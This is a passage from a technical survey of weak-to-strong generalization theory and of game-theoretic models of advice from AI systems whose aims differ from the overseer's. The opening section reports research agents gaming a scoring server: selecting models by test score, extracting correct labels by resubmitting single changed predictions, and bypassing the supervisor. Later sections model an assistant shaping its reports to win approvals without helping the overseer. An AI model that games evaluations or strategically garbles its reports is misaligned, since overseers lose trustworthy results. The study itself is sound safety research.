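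These experiments also show a problem with PGR, which divides by the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. On one safety dataset, that gap was only about 0.08 percentage points for the Qwen models, so a student that beat its supervisor by 0.82 points had a PGR of about 10. Anyone who didn't know how small the gap was would think the student had done extremely well. Le and colleagues caution that a small gap can also produce very large negative values, and they report PGR so that readers can compare their results with earlier work.

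### Information from the scoring server

The agents' workspaces contained no correct labels, but the agents could submit predictions to the scoring server as often as they liked. The methods described above don't need correct labels to run. However, the agents used scores based on correct labels to decide which methods, settings and trained models to keep, and a real overseer has no such scores.

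Even honest use of the server can inflate a result. Suppose 100 trained models are equally good in general, and their test accuracies vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point. The best of them will score, on average, about 2.5 points above the mean. If the ceiling is 10 points above the supervisor, picking that model adds about 0.25 to the PGR by luck. One agent repeatedly did something similar, training models from many random starting points, keeping the one with the best score, and using it to train the next generation.

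Some agents also extracted labels directly. An agent can change its prediction on a single test example, leave the rest alone, and submit again. If there are $N$ examples and the score is based on accuracy, the PGR changes by

$$\pm\frac{1}{N\,(\text{ceiling}-\text{weak supervisor})}.$$

With 1,000 examples and a gap of 20 points, that is a rise or fall of 0.005, and its direction reveals the correct label. In principle, $N+1$ submissions would reveal all the correct labels. The agents used the trick on the five examples they were least sure about.

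On the math and coding tasks, some agents bypassed the supervisor entirely. One found that the most common answer to a math problem was usually correct. Others ran the code to see whether it worked, or grouped solutions by the model that had written them. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks. Limiting submissions stopped the tricks only when the limit was extremely strict, around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that involved cheating.

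An overseer could still run such a search on tasks with known answers, then apply the best method to tasks without them. The closest test of this plan is the transfer to math and coding, where mixed results suggest that the overseer would also want at least a few correct answers from the new task. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves for a simple class of students that unlabeled data can't determine which weak supervisors a student should learn from, but a limited number of correct labels can.

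Chen, Wen and Kirchner's follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), studied problems that public benchmarks already measure, such as deception and sycophancy. Their agents' best methods reduced all ten targeted failures, and also worked on a held-out benchmark and on larger models. These methods outperformed those that 28 experienced researchers developed in up to eight hours. Chen and colleagues contrast these problems with scalable oversight and eliciting latent knowledge, where success is much harder to measure.

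On those harder problems, people would have to judge the agents' work themselves. Bowkis (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argues that this could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. Optimizing for human reviewers' approval leaves the mistakes they are least likely to catch, much as the raters who saw only a log ended up rewarding hidden errors. Agents that share weights and training data are also likely to make the same mistakes, so agreement among nine of them may be weaker evidence than agreement among nine people.

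## When a student can outdo its teacher: the proofs

In the experiments, students trained on weak labels often became more accurate than the models that had produced the labels, by margins that ranged from very small to large. Since 2024, theorists have proved that this can happen and worked out conditions under which it does. Many of them call the weak supervisor a *teacher*. Their conditions matter most to an overseer who has no correct answers to test a student against, because that overseer can count on an improvement only if it follows from something known about the student, the labels or the task.

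### Why Blackwell's theorem allows it

Such improvements are consistent with Blackwell's theorem because the student has more than the supervisor's label for an item. It also reads the item itself and sees labels for thousands of other items. The supervisor computes each label from what it knows about an item, so the label is a garbling of that knowledge. By the theorem, nobody who has only the label can make better decisions about the item than someone who has everything the supervisor had.

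Those other labels are evidence about the *concept*, the rule that gives the right answer for any item. The concept is the state for the whole training set, while the state for a single item is its answer, such as whether a movie review is positive. One label reveals little about the concept, but a thousand labels on different items all give evidence about it. A student that has worked out the concept can apply it to its own, more detailed reading of each item.

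Blackwell's theorem still limits the student, because all the labels together are a garbling of what the supervisor learned about the concept. If the two models had the same prior, read the items equally well and reasoned perfectly, the student could never make better decisions than its supervisor. Any improvement must therefore come from the student's prior knowledge, its reading of the items, or the supervisor's failure to use its own information well.

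### Errors with and without a pattern

Suppose a student considers 1,000 candidate concepts, one of which is correct. It receives 400 labels, of which 30% are wrong. Each wrong concept disagrees with the correct one on 200 of the 400 items. The student picks the concept that matches the most labels.

If the errors are independent, like the results of coin flips, the correct concept fails to match about 120 labels, while each wrong concept fails to match about 200. A wrong concept can do as well as the correct one only if at least 100 of the 200 labels that distinguish them are wrong, when the expected number is 60. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent draws is likely to stray, puts the probability of this at no more than

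$$e^{-2\times200\times0.2^2}=e^{-16}\approx 1.1\times10^{-7}.$$

Adding this up over the 999 wrong concepts gives a probability of about 0.0001 that the student fails to find the correct one. If it finds the correct concept and can apply it without mistakes, it will always be right, even though its supervisor is right only 70% of the time. Each label carries about 0.12 bits of information, the same as the overseer's signal about the patch. Identifying one concept among 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so no method could do it reliably with far fewer than 84 labels.

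Suppose the supervisor is still right 70% of the time but follows a fixed, flawed rule. If the student can represent that rule, it becomes a 1,001st candidate and matches all 400 labels, while the correct concept still fails to match 120. The student learns the rule, including its errors, and more labels strengthen the evidence for it. Because the supervisor's accuracy is the same in both cases, an overseer can't use it to determine which case applies. With human labels, the flawed rule could be "answer as the overseer would", which is what the human simulator does.

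A student that starts out favoring the correct concept can take a while to switch to the rule, which is how EleutherAI explained why students overfit late in training. In this example the delay is short. Suppose the student initially assigns the correct concept a million times the probability of the rule, and that 30% of labels would be random errors if the correct concept had produced them. Each label then shifts the odds toward the rule by 0.88 bits on average, so after about 23 labels the two are about equally likely.

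Real errors usually have some pattern, but the correct concept can still match more labels than any wrong one. A wrong concept matches more labels than the correct one only if the labels are wrong on more than half of the items where the two concepts disagree. In the example, a wrong concept would have to reproduce more than 100 of the supervisor's 120 errors. The outcome depends on whether the student can represent a concept that reproduces most of the supervisor's errors without adding many of its own.

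### Errors surrounded by correct labels

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a condition of this kind for supervisors whose errors are not random. In their example, the supervisor labels a movie review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse is true, and otherwise gives no label. A student can improve on this supervisor by being more accurate than the supervisor on the reviews it labeled (*pseudolabel correction*) or by doing well on the reviews it left unlabeled (*coverage expansion*).

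A student that only counts words can match this supervisor exactly by giving weight to those two words and ignoring the rest. It then repeats all the supervisor's errors and is useless on the other reviews. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan instead gave their student representations from SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that places texts with similar meanings close together, so the student tends to classify a review and its paraphrases the same way. Suppose an enthusiastic review of a horror film calls the monster "horrible" and gets a negative label, while a paraphrase that calls the monster "incredible" gets a positive one. The student can match both labels only by treating the two texts differently. If most reviews like these have correct labels, it will probably classify both as positive.

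The theorem requires a property called *expansion*. Take all the positive reviews that have labels, and let $\alpha$ be the fraction with the wrong one. Consider any sufficiently large set of correctly labeled reviews that the student might get right. If this set is a fraction $x$ of the correctly labeled reviews, its paraphrases must include more than a fraction $cx$ of the mislabeled ones, for some constant $c$. If the student never changes its answer between a review and its paraphrases, and doesn't disagree with the labels too often, then

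$$\text{true error}\;\le\;\text{disagreement with the labels}+\alpha\left(1-\tfrac32c\right).$$

With $\alpha=0.3$, $c=0.9$ and a student that disagrees with 30% of the labels, the student's true error is at most 19.5%. Without expansion it could be as high as 60%, because the student's disagreements could all be new errors on top of the supervisor's. A more general version of the theorem covers students that, for most reviews, give the same answer to the review and most of its paraphrases.

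For reviews without labels, the theorem requires expansion toward both the correctly labeled and the mislabeled reviews. In the ideal case, where $c=1$ and even the smallest sets expand, a fully consistent student's error on them is at most

$$\frac{\text{disagreement with the labels}-\alpha}{1-2\alpha}.$$

The patch example used the same correction to recover the model's overall rate of good signals. If 30% of the labels are wrong and the student disagrees with 34% of all the labels, the student is wrong on at most 10% of the unlabeled reviews.

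Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan tested the theory on IMDb film reviews, using language models to write the paraphrases. The student's errors below are the worst of five training runs.

| Reviews with labels | Share mislabeled | Measured $c$ | Bound on the student's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected many labels on negative reviews but was slightly less accurate than the labels on positive ones, and the bounds correctly indicated the direction of the change in both cases. On unlabeled reviews, it misclassified about 16% of the negative ones and 29% of the positive ones, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The experiment used a single dataset and a very crude supervisor. The values of $c$ are also estimates, because finding the set of reviews that expands least would take too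 much computation.

### Measuring the improvement by the misfit

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study numerical predictions, such as a score for the quality of a reply. Their student keeps its pretrained representation fixed and trains only a final layer on top of it. Let $V$ be the set of predictors the student can reach in this way, $f$ the correct predictor, $w$ the supervisor and $s$ the trained student. Write $\|a-b\|^2$ for the average squared difference between two predictors' outputs. The result assumes that

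- $V$ is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members, as it does when the final layer is linear;
- $V$ contains the correct predictor $f$;
- training finds the member of $V$ closest to the supervisor.

Then

$$\|s-f\|^2\;\le\;\|w-f\|^2-\|s-w\|^2.$$

The last term is the *misfit*, the student's remaining error on the weak labels. The student improves on its supervisor by at least this amount.

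The proof treats predictors as points in space. The student $s$ is the point of $V$ closest to $w$. Because $V$ is convex, a small step from $s$ toward $f$ stays inside $V$, so it can't bring the student closer to $w$. The angle at $s$ between the directions to $f$ and to $w$ is therefore at least 90 degrees, and the inequality follows from a version of Pythagoras's theorem. If $V$ is a flat subspace, the angle is exactly 90 degrees and the improvement equals the misfit.

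For example, suppose the correct predictor is at $(0,0)$ and the student can reach any point on the horizontal axis. A supervisor at $(3,4)$ has a squared error of 25. The student ends up at $(3,0)$, with a squared error of 9 and a misfit of 16. It copies the horizontal part of the supervisor's error, which it can represent, but not the vertical part.

A supervisor at $(4,0)$ is more accurate, with an error of 16, but the student copies it exactly and has the same error, so the less accurate supervisor produces the better student. Li and Cai prove in general that the supervisors' own errors don't determine the student's error, even if one also knows how those errors are related to each other. An overseer who weights several supervisors to get the best combined prediction may therefore choose very bad weights for training a student. In simulations designed to show the effect, the rank correlation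 between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when the errors had no particular structure and 0.34 when they did. Li and Cai leave open how often this happens with real supervisors.

Charikar and colleagues found that the improvement was close to the misfit in simulations and when predicting properties of molecules. To choose among students trained by different supervisors, they suggest subtracting each student's misfit from its supervisor's error and taking the student with the lowest result. On one molecular dataset with eight supervisors, this picked the best student, although all eight students' errors were between 0.04 and 0.17 larger than the subtraction gave. The exact inequality assumes unlimited data and a student that can represent the correct predictor. A more general version adds error terms for when neither is true.

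A large misfit shows that the student has improved on its teacher only if the student can represent the correct predictor. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the two models so that the better one supervised, the misfit measured how much worse the student was than its teacher. The same happened when they gave the larger model too little pretraining data, because it then learned a worse representation than the smaller one.

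*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the inequality to cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classification. The misfit is then a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities that depends on their order. The theorem requires training to minimize the divergence from the student's probabilities to the supervisor's, whereas standard training minimizes it in the opposite direction. The usual final layer for classification also doesn't produce a convex set. The paper handles this by averaging the predictions of $k$ such layers, which adds an error term that shrinks as $k$ grows. In its experiments, 100 layers were enough for the misfit to track the improvement closely.

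### Matching every label and still improving

The misfit bound does not guarantee any improvement for a student that matches its supervisor perfectly. But a student can match every training label and still differ from its supervisor on other inputs. Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, analyze such a student, which could copy its supervisor exactly yet becomes far more accurate than it.

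In the model, each item has more numerical features than there are training labels, and the sign of one feature determines the correct answer. This feature belongs to a small group that varies more than the rest, and the group stands out more in the student's features than in the supervisor's. The supervisor trains on too few correct labels, so its accuracy approaches 50% as the problem grows. It then labels a much larger set of items for the student. Many weightings of the student's features match all these labels, and training finds the one with the smallest weights.

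The supervisor's rule contains a faint trace of the decisive feature, mixed with a great many irrelevant ones. The student's training favors features that vary a lot, since they need less weight to have the same effect, and the decisive feature is one of these. Its weight builds up as labels accumulate, while the supervisor's errors turn into tiny weights on a huge number of other features. On new items the effects of those weights largely cancel out, which is why statisticians call this *benign overfitting*. If $\lambda$ is the ratio of the surviving signal to this contamination, the student's accuracy is

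$$\frac12+\frac1\pi\arctan\lambda.$$

The student's accuracy is about 53% for $\lambda=0.1$, 75% for $\lambda=1$ and 97% for $\lambda=10$. If the number of weak labels grows fast enough with the size of the problem, $\lambda$ grows without limit and the accuracy approaches 100%. If the number of labels grows too slowly, the accuracy approaches 50%.

This is a stronger result than the example with 400 labels and independent errors, because the student could have represented the supervisor's mistakes. The student does need better features than its supervisor. If their features are of the same quality, the student can't become accurate by learning from a supervisor that is close to guessing. Wu and Sahai also expect the student to begin imitating its supervisor once labels greatly outnumber features. The jump from 50% to 100% requires the answer to depend on features that stand out exactly as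 the model assumes. That match is rarely so exact in practice, so Wu and Sahai expect smaller improvements there.

### Students without better features

A student can sometimes improve on a supervisor of the same kind. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) give both models the same $p$ features and the same training rule. The supervisor fits fewer than $p$ noisy labels, so it also fits some of the noise. The student then fits the supervisor's predictions on $m$ new items. If $m\ge p$, the student recovers the supervisor's coefficients exactly, so it does no better. If $m<p$, it keeps only the part of those coefficients that lies in an $m$-dimensional subspace that depends on the new items.

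Losing part of the coefficients can help if that part is mostly noise. Suppose a coefficient should be 1, but the supervisor's estimate of it has an error variance of 4. Keeping the estimate costs 4 on average, while replacing it with zero costs only 1. If the error variance were 0.25, keeping the estimate would be better. The student's subspace tends to preserve the coefficients of features that vary a lot, so the result depends on how the features vary:

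- If all features vary equally, the student loses signal and noise in the same proportion and doesn't improve.
- If the variance of the $i$th feature is $i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ between 1 and 2, the student improves whenever $m$ is a fixed fraction of $p$ below 1.
- If $\alpha$ is between 2 and about 2.41, that fraction must also exceed a threshold.

This student has only a garbled version of what the supervisor learned and reads the items no better than the supervisor does. By Blackwell's theorem, it can outdo the supervisor only if the supervisor's predictions were worse than its data allowed, so this mechanism offers little to a careful overseer.

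Zeinalpour and Najafi then give the student more features than its supervisor. Either the number of weak labels or the number of student features can now be the *active bottleneck*, the scarcer resource that filters out the supervisor's errors. When labels are the bottleneck, the student improves only within a certain range of $m$, and too many labels remove the improvement. Busbridge and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern when they trained language models on other models' outputs.

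With well-chosen training settings, the improvement can be large. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies students with many random features and finds cases where the student's error is proportional to the square of the supervisor's. Cutting the supervisor's error to a tenth then cuts the student's to a hundredth, which is the best that an earlier lower bound allows. With other stopping times, the improvement can be smaller or disappear. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies training with a penalty on large weights instead. It shows that the student's error can fall with more data at the best rate any method could achieve, even if the supervisor's error doesn't fall at all. An overseer would still need to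 find the right settings, and Burns and colleagues needed correct answers to find the best time to stop.

### What pretraining contributes

Most of these results take the student's features as given. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, examine how pretraining makes the improvement possible. In their model, the student has to find the concept, which is a direction in a $d$-dimensional space. A random starting direction has a correlation of about $1/\sqrt d$ with the correct one, or 0.01 when $d=10{,}000$. For concepts with no simple trend to follow, a student that starts from a random direction makes almost no progress when the number of labels is proportional to $d$, even if every label is correct.

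Yao and colleagues model pretraining as finding the direction in which unlabeled data vary most. If this direction is close enough to the concept, training on weak labels brings the student closer. With more labels, a bound on the student's expected distance from the concept falls toward a floor that depends partly on the supervisor's systematic errors. The bound alone doesn't show that the student outdoes its supervisor, because the supervisor may also be close to the concept. In simulations, students that started close to the concept overtook the supervisor, but slowly drifted back toward its level of error if training went on too long.

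They also trained students from checkpoints saved during pretraining, 154 from the language model Pythia-6.9B and 317 from OLMo-7B. Models with about a billion parameters supervised the students by labeling which replies were more helpful or less harmful. Students from the earliest checkpoints did worse than their supervisors, later ones did better, and the improvement eventually leveled off. A linear probe's accuracy at reading the correct answers from a checkpoint predicted the student's success better than the checkpoint's pretraining loss did. This is partly due to the design, since the student was itself a linear layer on top of a frozen network.

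In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026), the student is a two-layer network that has learned in pretraining which $s$-dimensional subspace contains the direction for a task, but not the direction itself. Its supervisor is a small network that specializes in the task. Awano and Suzuki prove that the number of weak labels the student needs to find the direction grows roughly as $s^{3/2}$ and doesn't depend on the much larger number of input dimensions. This makes precise the idea that a supervisor only has to elicit what the student has already learned.

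In the simulation, the inputs had 1,024 dimensions and the subspace had 128. Under weak supervision, the task's neurons that started with enough alignment and met a condition on their signs reached a correlation of about 0.95 with the correct direction within 10,000 steps. Neurons for a related task kept their own direction. Training directly on the true reward for the task had not finished after 20 million steps, and it pulled the other task's neurons toward the new direction. The two methods differed in more than whether the labels were weak or correct, because the weakly supervised student also trained on inputs drawn mostly from the relevant subspace and used a transformed version of the labels.

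The theorem guarantees that the student finds the direction only to within a margin set partly by the supervisor's errors, so it doesn't show that the student becomes better than its supervisor at the supervisor's own task. Awano and Suzuki count the student as stronger because it learns the task while keeping other abilities that the supervisor never had.

### What an overseer can check without correct answers

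An overseer needs only the student, the labels and unlabeled items to measure some of what these theorems require. Other requirements concern the correct answers.

| Requirement or quantity | Can an overseer check it without correct answers? |
|---|---|
| How far the student departs from the weak labels | Yes |
| Whether the student answers paraphrases consistently | Yes |
| How the student's features vary, and whether they outnumber the labels | Yes |
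| How often the supervisor is wrong | Only with assumptions about its errors |
| Whether mislabeled items are close to correctly labeled ones | No |
| Whether the student can represent the correct concept | No |
| Whether pretraining put the student close to the concept | No |

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan prove that a finite sample is enough to estimate expansion, but the sample needs correct labels to separate the supervisor's errors from its correct answers.

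This missing information can reverse an overseer's decision. Li and Cai give an example with three features, $u$, $z$ and $v$, each of which is $+1$ or $-1$ at random. The student can use $u$ and $z$ but not $v$. Supervisor 1 predicts $2u+z+v$, so its student learns $2u+z$. Supervisor 2 predicts $-2u+z-v$, so its student learns $-2u+z$. The correct answer is either $\tfrac12u+v$ or exactly the negative of that. The average squared errors are:

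| | Correct answer is $\tfrac12u+v$ | Correct answer is $-\tfrac12u-v$ |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student of supervisor 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student of supervisor 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |

Without correct answers, an overseer sees the same data in both cases. The misfit is 1 for both students in both cases, yet training on supervisor 1's labels raises the error by 1 in one case and lowers it by 3 in the other. The misfit bound doesn't apply, because the correct answer depends on $v$, which the student can't use. If the overseer knew that the student could represent the correct answer, it could conclude from the misfit that each student improved on its supervisor, but it still couldn't generally tell from the misfit how to weight the supervisors to get the best student.

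A small number of correct labels can be enough to make that choice. If an overseer uses $n$ randomly chosen correct labels to decide how to weight $k$ supervisors, then in Li and Cai's setting the expected extra error compared with the best weights is at most $(k-1)B/n$, where $B$ is an upper limit on the average squared size of the correct labels for any item. With five supervisors, $B=1$ and 400 correct labels, this bound is 0.01, regardless of how many features the student's representation has.

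Random checks can still miss rare cases that matter a lot, and the guarantee becomes weak if $B$ has to be very large to cover them. If one item in 1,000 involves hidden tampering, a random sample of 400 items will include no such case about two thirds of the time. If people can't recognize the tampering when they look at it, they will also mislabel any tampered items that are in the sample.

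## Advice from AI systems with aims of their own

In most of the cases so far, a log, a camera or a lack of time made the overseer's view coarse. An AI system that writes its own reports can also choose how coarse they are. In an assistance game it has no reason to mislead, because it shares the human's payoff. Economists have long studied advice without a shared payoff, where a better-informed *sender* would gain if the *receiver* chose something other than what is best for herself.

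### Choosing the garbling

In *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), the sender has the unusual power to commit to a reporting rule before it learns the state, and the receiver knows the rule. In Blackwell's terms, the sender picks the garbling matrix $M$. The paper's example is a prosecutor who designs an investigation to persuade a judge, but the same numbers work for patches.

Suppose 30% of patches are sound and an assistant knows which ones. The overseer earns 1 for approving a sound patch or rejecting a flawed one, and 0 otherwise. Without advice she rejects everything and is right 70% of the time. Training has rewarded the assistant only for approvals. If it told the truth, she would approve 30% of patches. Its best rule recommends every sound patch and also three sevenths of the flawed ones:

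$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\3/7&4/7\end{pmatrix},$$

where the rows are sound and flawed and the columns are "approve" and "reject". The assistant now recommends approval with probability $0.3+0.7\times\tfrac37=0.6$. Half of those patches are sound, so the overseer loses nothing by following the recommendation, and the model assumes that she settles ties in the sender's favor. She is right about the 40% she rejects and about half of the 60% she approves. That makes 70%, exactly what she had without advice.

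The advice carries about 0.28 bits about each patch and changes her decision on 60% of them, but it is worth nothing to her. Being more suspicious wouldn't help, because she already knows the rule and has drawn the right conclusions from it.

The assistant can't get approval more than 60% of the time because the overseer's posteriors must average to her prior. She approves only at a posterior of at least 0.5, and with a prior of 0.3 that can happen at most $0.3/0.5$ of the time. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this averaging is the only constraint a Bayesian receiver imposes, so some reporting rule can produce any distribution of posteriors whose mean is the prior. The sender's best expected payoff is found by plotting its payoff against the receiver's posterior $p$ and taking the smallest concave function that is nowhere below it, evaluated at the prior. Here the payoff jumps from 0 to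 1 at $p=0.5$, and the concave function is $2p$ up to that point, which gives 0.6 at the prior of 0.3.

The overseer could do better if she made a commitment of her own. Suppose she announces that she will approve only patches that are at least 90% likely to be sound. The assistant's best response is to recommend a third of all patches, and she then makes the right decision on 97% of patches. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that a receiver who can fully commit can force the sender to disclose everything by taking the sender's least favorite action whenever she is uncertain. The promise would be hard to keep, because she would have to reject a patch that she thought was 80% likely to be sound.

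A separate test also helps, even a poor one. Suppose the overseer can run a test that is right 70% of the time, whether or not the patch is sound. Its errors are independent of the assistant's report, and the assistant has to fix its rule before it sees the result. The test alone would not improve her decisions, because a pass raises the probability that a patch is sound only from 0.3 to 0.5. But if the assistant kept its old rule, she would now reject any recommended patch that failed the test. The same concave-function method shows that the assistant's new best rule is to recommend three sevenths of all patches, of which 70% are sound. That is just enough for her to approve a recommended patch even after it fails the test. Her accuracy rises to 87%, although the test result never changes her decision.

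### Advice without commitment

Commitment is a reasonable assumption for a drug company that has to register a trial before running it. It may also be reasonable for a language model whose developer fixes the weights before release. Without commitment, in the one-patch example, an assistant rewarded for approvals would recommend every patch. Its recommendation would carry no information, and the overseer would go back to rejecting everything.

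*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies the cases in between. The report follows the announced rule with some probability, and otherwise the sender chooses the message. The reader can't tell which has happened. In the patch example, let $\chi$ be the probability that the assistant follows its rule. If $\chi$ is at least $4/7$, the assistant can make up for its unreliability by announcing a more honest rule and still get 60% of patches approved. If $\chi$ is below $4/7$, the overseer should ignore the assistant's reports even if the announced rule is fully honest. In both cases, she is right about 70% of the patches.

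Some communication is still possible without commitment if the conflict of interest is only partial. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes this kind of *cheap talk*, in which messages don't directly affect either side's payoff and nobody can verify them. Suppose a patch needs a share $m$ of a day's review. All values of $m$ from 0 to 1 are equally likely, and only the assistant knows the actual value. The overseer wants to spend $m$, while the assistant would prefer her to spend $m-a$. Each one's loss is the squared difference between the share she spends and the share they prefer.

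The assistant can't credibly report $m$ itself. If the overseer believed its figures, it would report $m-a$. If she corrected for that by adding $a$, it would have a reason to understate by more. It can only report which of several ranges $m$ falls in, and she responds by spending the midpoint of that range. At the boundary $m_i$ between two ranges, the assistant must be indifferent between the two reports, so its ideal $m_i-a$ lies halfway between the two midpoints. Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, derives the consequence:

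$$m_{i+1}-m_i=(m_i-m_{i-1})-4a.$$

Each range is shorter than the one below it by $4a$, and $p$ ranges fit between 0 and 1 only if $a<1/(2p(p-1))$. With $a=0.05$, the assistant can distinguish three ranges: 0 to 0.53, 0.53 to 0.87, and 0.87 to 1. Its reports are vaguest when it claims that little review is needed, which is the claim it has a motive to make.

| Bias $a$ | Most ranges the assistant can distinguish | Share of the variance in $m$ that its reports remove |
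|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0% |

These are the best cases. In another equilibrium, the overseer ignores every message and the assistant has no reason to send informative ones. Crawford and Sobel show that, under further assumptions, both sides prefer the most detailed equilibrium before the assistant learns the state. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected errors in the original proof that equilibria of this form exist, and the theorem still holds.

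If the assistant could commit to a reporting rule in advance, it would report $m$ exactly, however large its bias, and the overseer would lose nothing. This is because the assistant's expected loss under any rule is the variance in $m$ that remains after its report, plus $a^2$, and only the variance depends on the rule. Commitment would not help the overseer with the patches, where the assistant wants approval regardless of the state.

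Kamenica and Gentzkow find a similar split for a lobbyist whose ideal policy is a weighted average of the best policy for society and some fixed extreme policy. The lobbyist commissions a fully revealing study if the best policy has more than half the weight, and no study if it has less than half. This result doesn't depend on how extreme the fixed policy is. In general, bringing the sender's preferences closer to the receiver's can make the sender's reports either more or less informative. They can become less informative because a sender that needs to change the receiver's mind less can also tell the receiver less.

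### Many patches at once

An assistant usually reports on more than one thing, and the facts it reports on are often related. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, extend the one-patch example to $n$ unknown bits. In terms of patches, the overseer earns 1 for each correct decision in a batch, and the assistant, which sees the whole batch and commits to a rule, earns 1 for each approval. Patch $i$ is sound with probability $p_i$. Let $R_0$ be the number of correct decisions that the overseer expects to make without advice, and $R_{\max}$ the most she can expect under any rule that is optimal for the assistant. They prove that

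$$R_{\max}\le\frac{n+R_0}{2}.$$

So the advice can prevent at most half of the errors she would make without it. She can be right at least half the time by following the prior, so $R_0\ge n/2$, and therefore $R_{\max}$ is at most 1.5 times $R_0$.

The proof is short. For any single patch, count 1 if she decides correctly and another 1 if she approves. The total is at most 1 for a flawed patch and at most 2 for a sound one. If $R$ is her expected number of correct decisions and $S$ the expected number of approvals, then

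$$R+S\le n+\sum_i p_i.$$

The more approvals the assistant can get, the fewer correct decisions are left for her. It remains to show that it can get many. One rule available to it is to draw an imaginary batch from the prior and show her the real and imaginary batches side by side without indicating which is which. Each is equally likely to be real, so a patch that is sound in either one is at least 50% likely to be sound, and she approves it. This gets patch $i$ approved with probability $1-(1-p_i)^2=2p_i-p_i^2$. An optimal rule does at least as well in total, so

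$$R_{\max}\le\sum_i\big(1-p_i+p_i^2\big)=\sum_i\big(1-q_i+q_i^2\big),$$

where $q_i$ is the smaller of $p_i$ and $1-p_i$, which is her error rate on patch $i$ without advice. Her accuracy without advice is $1-q_i$, so she gains at most $q_i^2$ per patch. Since $q_i$ is at most one half, that is no more than $q_i/2$. If every patch is sound with probability 0.3, her accuracy rises from 70% to at most 79%.

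If the patches are independent, she gains nothing, because the assistant can apply the one-patch rule to each patch separately and get as many approvals as any rule could. The inequality then holds with equality. Her gain is also small when the patches are nearly independent. Yachbes and Tardos show that it is at most $\eta n$ when every batch is at least $1-\eta$ times as likely as it would be with independent patches.

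Correlation helps the overseer because a hint about one patch can give away others. In their example with six patches, 1 stands for sound and 0 for flawed, and the assistant sorts the possible batches like this:

| Recommendation | Batches behind it, with their probabilities |
|---|---|
| 100111 | 100101 (0.1), 100110 (0.1) |
| 011111 | 001000 (0.2), 010111 (0.2) |
| 111011 | 100011 (0.1), 111000 (0.1) |
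| 111111 | 010111 (0.1), 111000 (0.1) |

The first recommendation puts the last two patches at even odds, which the assistant needs for her to approve both. But the two batches that produce it agree on the first four patches, so she learns those for certain. Overall, she averages 3.9 correct decisions, compared with 3.1 without advice, a ratio of 39/31, or about 1.26. The assistant gets 5 approvals, while independent patches with the same individual probabilities would have given it 5.8. The true limit on the ratio is between 1.26 and 1.5.

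An overseer with a single misaligned adviser may therefore get a little useful information as a by-product, but she can't count on any.

### Rival advisers

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, ask whether she could do better with several systems that are misaligned in different ways. Each developer commits to a conversation rule, which in practice means deploying a model with fixed weights. The user knows the rules, talks to the systems over several rounds, and then chooses an action $a$. Her payoff in state $y$ is $u(a,y)$, and system $i$'s payoff is $U_i(a,y)$, all between 0 and 1. The main assumption is that some weighted average of the systems' payoffs is close to hers. There must be nonnegative weights $w_i$ that add up to 1 and a constant $c$ such that

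$$\Big|\sum_i w_iU_i(a,y)+c-u(a,y)\Big|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every action and state.}$$

Geometrically, the overseer's payoff function lies within $\varepsilon$ of the *convex hull* of the AI systems' payoff functions, up to a constant. No single system's payoff function has to be close to hers, and she doesn't need to know which weighted average of them is close.

Their illustration is a doctor who consults diagnostic models built by drug companies. Each model favors better treatment, other things being equal, but also favors its own company's drugs. With two companies, the payoffs might be:

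| Better drug for the patient | Drug the doctor prescribes | Doctor's payoff | Payoff of A's model | Payoff of B's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| A | B | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| B | A | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| B | B | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Each model prefers its own company's drug for every patient. But the average of the models' payoffs equals the doctor's payoff in every row, so the condition holds with $\varepsilon=0$.

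Now suppose the models' rules give the doctor an average payoff of 0.6, and either model could raise it to 0.7 by revealing everything. The two models' payoffs always add up to twice the doctor's, so revealing everything would raise their total from 1.2 to 1.4. At least one model would gain, so it has a reason to reveal everything. The current rules are therefore not a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no system can do better by changing only its own rule. The general proof uses the same argument with the weights $w_i$. It applies the approximation twice, to the payoffs in equilibrium and to those after full disclosure, so the user may lose up to $2\varepsilon$.

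The argument requires the overseer to respond in the same way whichever system reveals the information. Collina and colleagues give three theorems that ensure this in different ways. The benchmark in the table is what she would get from one perfectly aligned system.

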